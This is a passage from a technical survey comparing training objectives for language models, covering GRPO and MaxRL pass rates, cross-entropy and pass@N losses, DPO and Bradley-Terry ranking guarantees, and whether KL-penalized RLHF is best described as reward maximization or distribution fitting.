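The GRPO model solved hardly more mazes with 256 attempts than with one. On GSM8K, GRPO pushed the pass rates of most training questions to nearly 0 or nearly 1, whereas MaxRL left many in between. GRPO led early in the run, but MaxRL overtook it after about 30 passes over the data.

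The difference at pass@1 was smaller with larger models (1.7 and 4 billion parameters). After training on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. GRPO also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same success rate over repeated attempts, assuming a perfect checker.

These results support training on $\log p$ more than treating it as the goal, because they mostly compare pass rates. MaxRL even beat other methods on the quantities those methods directly optimize. RLOO follows the gradient of pass@1 but reached only 27.5% on GSM8K, against MaxRL's 33.2%. PKPO, set to maximize pass@16, reached a pass@16 of 53.6%, against 60.3% for MaxRL. One possible reason is that the gradient of pass@16 weights a question by $16(1-p)^{15}$. This weight is 13.8 at a pass rate of 0.01 but only 0.0005 at 0.5, so training nearly ignores a question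 once the model gets it right half the time.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that, with graded rewards, training on expected reward could produce a lower average reward than training on a different objective. Their method, TailRL, picks a random threshold and maximizes the average log-probability of exceeding it. In one test, a model rewrote slow programs and earned a reward equal to the speedup, or zero if the new program was incorrect. With GRPO and RLOO, which train on expected reward, the model settled on copying the original program, which earns exactly 1, and its average reward was just below 1. With TailRL, it produced more incorrect programs but averaged 2.92. The best of 1,024 attempts gave an average speedup of 7.7 times with TailRL and 0.98 times with GRPO. Training on expected reward did worse because the model stopped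 trying the risky rewrites it could have learned from.

The advantage of the logarithm may not hold everywhere. In early runs for *ANCORA* (2026), dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gave no large or consistent difference in final performance, though this was not a controlled comparison. Larger steps may also explain some of MaxRL's advantage over GRPO, because Tajwar and colleagues trained language models with the same learning rate for each method, and MaxRL's gradients were larger.

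### Cross-entropy fine-tuning and repeated attempts

If maximizing $\log p$ is good for repeated attempts, supervised training on cross-entropy should be too. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that it can do the opposite on new questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 12,000 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The model learned to give answers directly, without written reasoning, and they tested it on 500 other problems:

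| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

They attribute the decline to overconfidence and illustrate it with two models answering two questions. The overconfident model always answers the first question correctly and the second incorrectly, so its pass@$N$ is 50% for every $N$. The other model answers each question correctly with probability 0.1, so its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@$N$ exceeds 50% at seven attempts and approaches 100% as $N$ grows. The GRPO model on the mazes resembled the overconfident model, since extra attempts barely helped it.

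The fine-tuned Llama model became steadily more confident over the four epochs. Chen, Raventós and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token. By the end, that probability was often high, but only a small share of these confident answers were correct. When a confident answer is wrong, drawing more samples mostly repeats it. Easy problems contributed most to the decline. Late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems already made pass@256 worse on test questions.

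The example with two questions shows a conflict between pass@1 and pass@$N$, but cross-entropy doesn't favor the overconfident model there, since that model's cross-entropy is infinite and the other's is 2.3 nats. Chen, Raventós and colleagues treat minimizing cross-entropy as equivalent to maximizing pass@1, but this is true only for a single question, because cross-entropy weights each question by $1/p$. The harm must therefore come from generalization. Training rewards certainty on the training examples, and the model becomes equally certain on new ones, where it is often wrong, as with the image classifiers whose test loss rose while their test error fell.

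### A loss for several attempts

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose replacing $p$ in the cross-entropy with the probability of success in $N$ attempts:

$$\ell_N = -\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

With $N = 1$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $N$, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N\,p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For $N = 256$, this factor is 0.88 at $p = 0.001$, 0.21 at $p = 0.01$ and about 0.00003 at $p = 0.05$. Once the correct answer is likely to appear among 256 samples, training almost stops raising its probability.

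The new loss kept the model less confident and improved its results over many attempts. The best $N$ depended on how many attempts the user would draw, and was usually close to that number. Cross-entropy did less harm when the training solutions included written reasoning. Its pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five. After five epochs, an approximate version of the new loss with $N = 64$ had a higher pass@64, 64.3%, but a lower pass@1, 7.8% against 9.9% for cross-entropy.

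In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) found a similar trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Training for 64 attempts lowered pass@1 on MATH by 2.28 percentage points and raised pass@64 by 7.80 points. With standard errors of about 1.6 and 2.2 points, the gain is much clearer than the loss. They also derived weights for majority voting, in which the system returns the most common of several answers. A correct answer with a probability of 0.35 usually wins the vote if no other answer exceeds 0.1, so most of the weight goes to questions where the vote is close.

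### The same optimum

Davis and Recht suggest not worrying much about the choice of $h$, because under any increasing function of the pass rate, the best possible model answers every question correctly with probability 1. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between log loss and hinge loss for a classifier, where the best choice varies by task and neither has "magical properties". For a single question, the objectives agree even before training reaches the optimum, because anything that raises $p$ raises every $h(p)$. For several questions, the argument holds only if the model is expressive enough and training reaches the global optimum. Davis and Recht acknowledge that $h$ may affect how training proceeds, and that its practical effects on several questions are hard to predict.

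The fine-tuning experiments show how much those conditions leave undetermined. Cross-entropy and the loss for $N$ attempts are both lowest when every training answer has a probability of 1, so Davis and Recht's argument applies to both. Yet four epochs on the same problems with each loss produced models that differed in confidence and success rate. The loss for $N = 256$ attempts is already within two millionths of a nat of its minimum when a training answer has a probability of only 0.05. Cross-entropy is still 3.0 nats above its minimum at that probability, so training with it continues to raise the probability.

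The shared optimum also applies only to the training questions. A model that gives every training answer a probability of 1 may still spread its probability over many answers to a new question or put it all on a wrong one. In the cross-entropy run on direct answers, the checkpoint after the fourth epoch was best for a user who takes one answer, and the one after the first epoch was best for a user who can check 4,000.

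## Preference losses and the correct ranking of answers

No program can check whether a poem or a piece of advice is correct, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers turn these comparisons into a loss by assuming that every answer has a hidden reward and that people usually choose the answer with the higher reward.

### A loss for comparisons

The usual version of this assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. For a prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

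$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, people prefer it 73% of the time, and if its reward is 3 higher, they prefer it 95% of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change them.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to estimate $r$. On a pair in which someone preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, its loss is

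$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the logistic loss applied to the difference between two scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence keeps the language model close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage.

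*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. It starts from the policy that is optimal for a reward $r$ under the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. DPO puts the language model itself in place of $\pi^*$, so that each answer has an *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It then applies the reward model's loss to these implicit rewards:

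$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The natural target for both losses is the *ranking error*, the share of pairs in which the less preferred answer has the higher score. For DPO, the score can be either the implicit reward or the answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability because users receive answers sampled from $\pi_\theta$.

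The two scores can rank the answers differently. Suppose the reference model is eight times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, and training reduces this ratio to two. The implicit reward is now higher for the preferred answer, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626, but the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected answer.

### One pair that no model can separate

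Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether a low surrogate loss guarantees a low ranking error for neural networks. They look for an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, which limits the excess ranking error within a class of models by some function $\Gamma$ of the excess loss, after correcting for minimizability gaps. Their negative result concerns classes of scoring functions $h$ with two properties:

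- A class is *regular* if, for any prompt, any two answers and either preference between them, some function in the class orders the answers correctly.
- A class is *equicontinuous*, in their unusually weak sense, if for every $\epsilon > 0$ there are a prompt and two different answers whose scores differ by less than $\epsilon$ under every function in the class.

Their Theorem 4.3 applies to a class that has both properties and contains the function that scores everything zero. If a non-decreasing $\Gamma$, continuous at zero, satisfies the bound for every function in the class and every distribution, then $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for all $t \ge 0$. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

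The proof needs only one pair of answers, $y$ and $y'$, of which people always prefer $y'$. By equicontinuity, we can choose the pair so that no function separates the scores by as much as $\epsilon$. By regularity, some function orders the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error is zero. The zero function produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as choosing $y$, so its error is 1. Its loss is $\Phi(0)$, where $\Phi$ is the surrogate, and no function in the class has a loss below $\Phi(\epsilon)$. The minimizability gaps are zero because there is only one pair, so the bound requires

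$$1 \le \Gamma\big(\Phi(0) - \Phi(\epsilon)\big)$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the right-hand side approaches $\Gamma(0)$, which must therefore be at least 1. With the logistic loss, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the zero function is wrong every time, even though its loss is within 0.005 nats of the best possible. The result doesn't depend on the rule about ties, because regularity also guarantees a function that puts $y$ slightly ahead and has an excess loss of less than 0.01 nats.

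In this example, one can minimize the *excess* surrogate loss to zero and still have an arbitrarily high ranking error. Mohri and Zhong describe the result as holding for the surrogate loss itself, but that loss never falls much below 0.69 here. As in classification, the average logistic loss divided by $\log 2$ is an upper bound on the ranking error, so an average loss of 0.07 nats guarantees a ranking error of at most about 10%.

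It is also unclear whether the theorem covers large language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that it does because these models are continuous mappings, but elsewhere they treat the models' scores as unbounded. For each pair of answers, a regular class contains a function that gives the two different scores. If the class also lets us multiply its functions by any positive number, that difference can grow without limit, so the class can't be equicontinuous. For models that can scale their outputs in this way, Mohri and Zhong prove that driving the DPO loss to zero also brings the ranking error to zero, provided there are finitely many pairs, the labels contain no noise and the model can order every pair correctly. The negative theorem fits models whose scores can't move far, which they say is often the case when fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters.

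### Margins and near-synonyms

Mohri and Zhong prove that if every function in the class separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, the excess ranking error would be at most $1/(\beta\gamma)$ times the excess logistic loss, again apart from minimizability gaps. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, an excess loss of 0.02 nats would allow an excess error of at most 4%. But a continuous network can't meet this condition if its preference between two answers depends on the prompt, because the difference in scores must pass through zero as the prompt changes.

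They therefore put the margin into the loss, as $\Phi(u - \gamma)$, where $u$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's score is higher. A pair ordered correctly by less than $\gamma$ still incurs a substantial penalty. But the counterexample remains. On the pair that no function can separate, the zero function's loss is $\Phi(-\gamma)$, and the best possible loss is about the same. The bound for the shifted loss has an additional term for margins the model can't reach, and that term is close to 1 here.

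A fixed margin is also wrong for answers that mean nearly the same thing. If an annotator happened to choose an answer that gives a meeting time as "3 pm" over one that gives it as "3 p.m.", a fixed margin would push the model to separate the two as widely as a helpful answer and a dangerous one, perhaps by learning a rule about punctuation. Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two answers.

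They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of compared answers, and measured ranking accuracy on test pairs. SimPO is an earlier method with a fixed margin and no reference model:

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with distinct meanings | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Answers with similar meanings | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

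The largest gain is on the most ambiguous pairs, as the theory predicts. Another test fits the explanation less well. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, DPO's loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to SA-DPO relaxing the margin, but standard DPO has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO ended up separating the near-synonyms more widely, by 6.32 compared with 1.70 for DPO.

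Finally, Mohri and Zhong compared answers from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 prompts, with a model called PairRM as the judge. The SA-DPO version beat the DPO version in 58.5% of the comparisons. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so this is modest evidence of better answers. They don't report a similar comparison with SimPO, which would show whether the gain comes from adapting the margin or from having any margin at all.

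### Ranking three or more answers

With three or more answers, the difficulty can lie in the data format instead of the model class. In Cheng and Duchi's setting, each example is a single comparison, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that it is a win for item $i$ over item $j$. They score each item by its share of every other item's losses:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_l p_{lj}}$$

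The target is to put the items in the order of these scores. An invented set of 100 comparisons shows how it works:

| Winner | Over A | Over B | Over C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 5 | 1.03 |
| B | 10 | – | 30 | 1.36 |
| C | 10 | 5 | – | 0.61 |

The target order is B, A, C, because B accounts for half of A's losses and most of C's. The logistic loss on single comparisons gives the order A, B, C, with fitted rewards of about 1.3, 0.7 and 0. Cheng and Duchi show more generally (Proposition 1) that for three or more items, no surrogate that is convex in the scores and computed on single comparisons is consistent with the target, even if the model can represent any function.

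Collecting several comparisons per prompt solves the problem. Proposition 2 uses $m \ge k$ comparisons of the $k$ items. If every item has lost at least once, the program calculates the scores from the observed comparisons and trains the model to predict them by minimizing squared error. Otherwise it skips the prompt. Among the comparisons that $j$ lost, the expected share won by $i$ is exactly $p_{ij}/\sum_l p_{lj}$, and squared error is lowest at the expected value, so the model learns the target scores. In the example, with only three comparisons per prompt, the program would use about 19% of prompts. Chen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most data sets had a single rater or published only the majority's choice, so existing data sets often can't support the method.

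Proposition 1 doesn't show that the logistic loss gives a worse ranking. In the table, A beat B by 40 to 10, and many people would put A first. The two orders also agree when the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model and every pair is equally common, because the logistic loss then recovers the rewards, and ordering the items by reward matches Cheng and Duchi's target. The example meets neither condition, since its pairs differ in frequency and its majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

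Both negative results deny a guarantee that would hold for *every* distribution, so one bad distribution is enough to prove them. How much they matter in practice depends on how common such data are. If 2% of pairs are near-synonyms that a model can't separate, misordering all of them adds only two percentage points to the ranking error, and few users would mind. Cycles and uneven comparisons may matter more, because real preferences needn't follow a single scale. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* finds that the speed of learning depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect different answers.

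### How well trained models rank answers

In an early measurement from 2024, Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common data sets. On one data set, four models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, scored only 40% to 42%. Part of the reason is that people often prefer longer answers, which tend to have lower probabilities. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised these four models' scores to 53% or 54%.

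The reference model explains much of the rest. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, perfect training with either DPO or RLHF gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 100,000 times more likely than the preferred one, even perfect training leaves them in the wrong order. Such cases were uncommon, and for the same four models, perfect training would typically have ranked 93% to 99% of pairs correctly.

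Actual training stops far short of this. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when the validation loss reached its minimum. They prove that the model orders a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the preferred one. If $c$ is 50 nats and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.007. Training can instead lower the average loss by widening the log-probability gap on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

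Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the DPO loss can fall while a model still prefers the rejected answer. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal RLHF policy prefers the answers people chose. But the derivation of DPO doesn't need that condition, and the formula for perfect training holds without it. The two methods share an optimum even when it ranks the answers in the wrong order, so the result is better read as a limitation of both.

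Newer measurements are higher on familiar data. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. DPO ranked 65% to 82% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly. Their method, which gives larger margins to pairs the model finds difficult, ranked 77% to 84% correctly. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences, DPO averaged only 53% to 56%. It got about 90% of pairs right when the better answer also had the better style, but only 13% to 19% when the better answer had the worse style. Guessing would give 50%, so these models strongly favored style over substance, which near-ties between synonyms can't explain.

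### Is correct ranking the goal?

Ranking accuracy is measured on answers that someone else wrote, so a model that scores well may still write bad answers for its users. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality. They compared it with the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. Early in DPO training the two rose together. As the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with the base version of Llama-3-8B, AMaPO ranked slightly fewer UltraFeedback pairs correctly than SimPO (77.3% against 78.1%) but had a higher length-adjusted win rate (26.4% against 22.0%).

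Ranking accuracy can even favor the model with the lower average reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make the second answer likelier without making the first less likely. Two training sets lead DPO to opposite results:

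| Comparisons (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 1 with 3) | Probabilities after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

With the uneven data, DPO makes the best answer the least likely. Yet the DPO model ranks the more rewarding answer first in 50 of those 60 comparisons, while the second model does so in only 10. DPO does well on the ranking target, but the target is a poor guide to what users would receive.

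A separate reward model could avoid this, because it can learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly, and the second stage can then choose $\theta$ for a high average reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when the two methods diverge. They judge a policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and assume unlimited data and perfect optimization:

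| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Language model can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In the two cases where one method is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the other, the paper gives examples where it is strictly better. If neither model is adequate but the two can represent the same reward differences, DPO and RLHF perform equally well.

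DPO can also be at a disadvantage when data is limited, even if both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's squared error can be as low as order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. A reward model scores the finished answer, but a language model has to choose the first token based on the rewards that could follow, which can make all $d$ features relevant. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models learned people's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

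A ranking also leaves out how much better one answer is than another, so putting two good answers in the wrong order counts the same as ranking a dangerous answer above a safe one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings of how much better the preferred answer is, and proves that this can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed.

When people disagree, comparisons may not determine which answer is better on average. Suppose 70% of users value A 1 point above B, and 30% value B 5 points above A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 51% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.8 points on average. If every user instead valued A 0.055 points above B, A would still win 51% of comparisons but would be better on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking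 by average reward unless the data include information about who made each comparison.

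## RLHF with a KL penalty: maximizing reward or fitting a distribution

The second stage of RLHF trains a language model on a reward model's scores with a KL penalty. One can describe this as maximizing reward subject to that penalty or as fitting the model to a particular distribution. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, but researchers disagree about which explains why the method works.

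### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Writing the reward as $r = \beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ brings both terms under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators add up to some number $Z$ instead of one. Dividing them by $Z$ gives a proper distribution, the same one from which the derivation of DPO starts,

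$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The identity also applies to models that can't represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the best policy in any restricted class is the one with the smallest divergence to $\pi^*$.

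Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reference probability times $e^{r}$ | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Optimum for $\beta = 1$ | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Optimum for $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For $\beta = 1$, the third row adds up to $Z = 2.33$, so the highest possible value of the objective is $\log 2.33 = 0.84$. The reference model has no penalty, so it scores its expected reward, 0.6. This is 0.24 below the maximum, and the gap equals the divergence from the reference model to the optimum. A model that always gives answer 3 gets the highest reward, 2, but has a penalty of 2.30, so it scores $-0.30$.

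As $\beta$ shrinks, all the probability moves to answer 3. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the value of $\beta$ at which two answers become equally likely. It is the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. For answers 2 and 3 this is $1/\log 4$, or 0.72. The optimal policy gives more probability to answer 2, which has the higher reference probability, when $\beta$ is above 0.72, and to answer 3, which has the higher reward, when $\beta$ is below it.

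If several answers tie for the highest reward, a small $\beta$ leaves them in the same proportions as in the reference model. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the limit as $\beta \to 0$ is therefore the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence that the reward provides. The optimum $\pi^*$ is then the posterior, and training approximates it.

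Subtracting the highest reward from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged and makes the evidence, $e^{r/\beta}$, at most 1, so we can use it as a probability. With $\beta = 1$, the three answers get the values 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If we draw answers from the reference model and keep each with this probability, the kept answers follow $\pi^*$ exactly, without any training. It takes about three draws to get one kept answer.

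Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates two decisions. Developers first decide which distribution they want and then choose a method for approximating it, such as training or filtering. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one.

This reading matters for predicting how a fine-tuned model will behave. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) study language models as predictors of text. They describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition such a predictor, along with prompting, but are unsure whether this is the best framework for RLHF.

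### An argument against the reward description

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their argument has two premises:

- Maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes the model degenerate, so that it produces only a few texts.
- Minimizing a divergence by methods that aren't reinforcement learning works well.

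They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

### Does reward alone make a model degenerate?

The first premise correctly describes the optimum when a single answer has the highest reward. In the example, a model that maximizes expected reward always gives answer 3. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite experiments in translation, summarization and dialogue in which maximizing reward made text less fluent and less varied.

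When answers can be checked, however, a model that always writes the same correct proof earns a reward of 1, and so does a model that writes a hundred different correct proofs. Dymetman points out that expected reward is the same for all such models, so it neither favors collapse nor prevents it.

By 2025 many developers were training reasoning models on checkable answers without a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of early attempts to reproduce that model, names six recipes that omit the penalty (Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1) and two that keep it (Light-R1 and Logic-RL). *Magistral* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also omit it, making eight out of ten. These ten aren't a random sample, so the share across the field could be quite different. Practice was still divided in late 2026, when *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*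 (2026) kept the penalty, arguing that the objective has no non-degenerate optimum without it.

Developers gave several reasons for dropping the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so the penalty is unnecessary. The Magistral team found that the model moved far away even with the penalty, and decided that computing it wasn't worth storing a reference model. For Aryabhata 2, the trained model and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs. The Skywork-OR1 team found in a comparison that the penalty pulled the model back toward the reference model, and the trained model's score on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

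Other comparisons give mixed results:

- In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from GRPO changed average accuracy from 53.4% to 54.0%.
- In *APO* (2025), a model that reads images and text learned visual mathematics faster without the penalty, but later got worse while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model was also better on general tests.
- In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) delayed the collapse of GRPO training but gave substantially lower accuracy.
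- In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty made more and more errors when the only reward came at the end of a sequence. The penalty there was on the distance from the model that had generated the latest batch, so it worked more like a trust region than like a prior.

The first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim. Maximizing reward alone can produce good reasoning models, although it is less stable in some settings and can damage other skills.

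The penalty also does not reliably prevent collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues show that $\pi^*$ often has little variety at commonly used values of $\beta$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$ the higher-reward answer is $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other under $\pi^*$. If two correct answers earn the same reward and one is 15 times as likely as the other under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely under $\pi^*$, whatever the value of $\beta$.

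They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, giving both outputs the same reward of 1. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, whatever the strength of the penalty. Most settled on 1, which the original model already preferred. The optimum doesn't fully explain this result, because it keeps the two numbers in their original proportions, and runs that settled on 2 had moved away from those proportions.

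Researchers also disagree about the cause of collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the expected reward and describes the KL penalty as only an opposing force that needs careful tuning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the divergence, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ penalizes a model only slightly for ignoring some of the good answers. It adds a second loss to GRPO that rewards spreading probability over those answers. If the second explanation is right, models collapse because of the same divergence that Korbak and colleagues credit with keeping them varied.

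### Fitting a distribution without reinforcement learning

To support the second premise, Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. This divergence averages over the target's answers rather than the model's own, so minimizing it isn't equivalent to maximizing a reward. The method's results were comparable to those of RLHF's objective.

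Later work supports the premise. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that ordinary supervised training on answers from the reference model, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, can minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. On Qwen3 models with equal budgets, this did about as well as standard methods. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) sets an explicit target distribution and uses a family of divergences that lie between $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. At one end, the model keeps more variety but also gives more probability to poor answers, while at the other it is more precise but concentrates on fewer answers.

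A small experiment by Dymetman shows how much the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence can matter. The task is to write three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, so that the last matches the first. The original model succeeds 35% of the time. The trained model's third symbol depends only on its second, so the model can't represent the ideal distribution over all nine correct sequences. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta$ at 0.1 or below, nearly all of it went to 000. Minimizing the divergence in the other order kept the model's outputs varied, but it succeeded only 39% of the time.

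Both procedures minimize a divergence, yet one led to collapse and the other hardly taught the model the task. Whether divergence minimization works well depends on which divergence is used and whether the model can fit the target.

The comparison is also flawed. The methods in the second premise don't use reinforcement learning, but they still depend on reward, because the reward determines the target. If every answer had the same reward, $\pi^*$ would equal the reference model and there would be nothing to learn. The evidence for the two premises compares reward without a divergence to reward with one, so it can't show that the reward contributes less to the success of RLHF.

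### Two descriptions of one objective

Korbak and colleagues concede that one can write the penalized objective as an expected reward, with the reward changed to

$$r'(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

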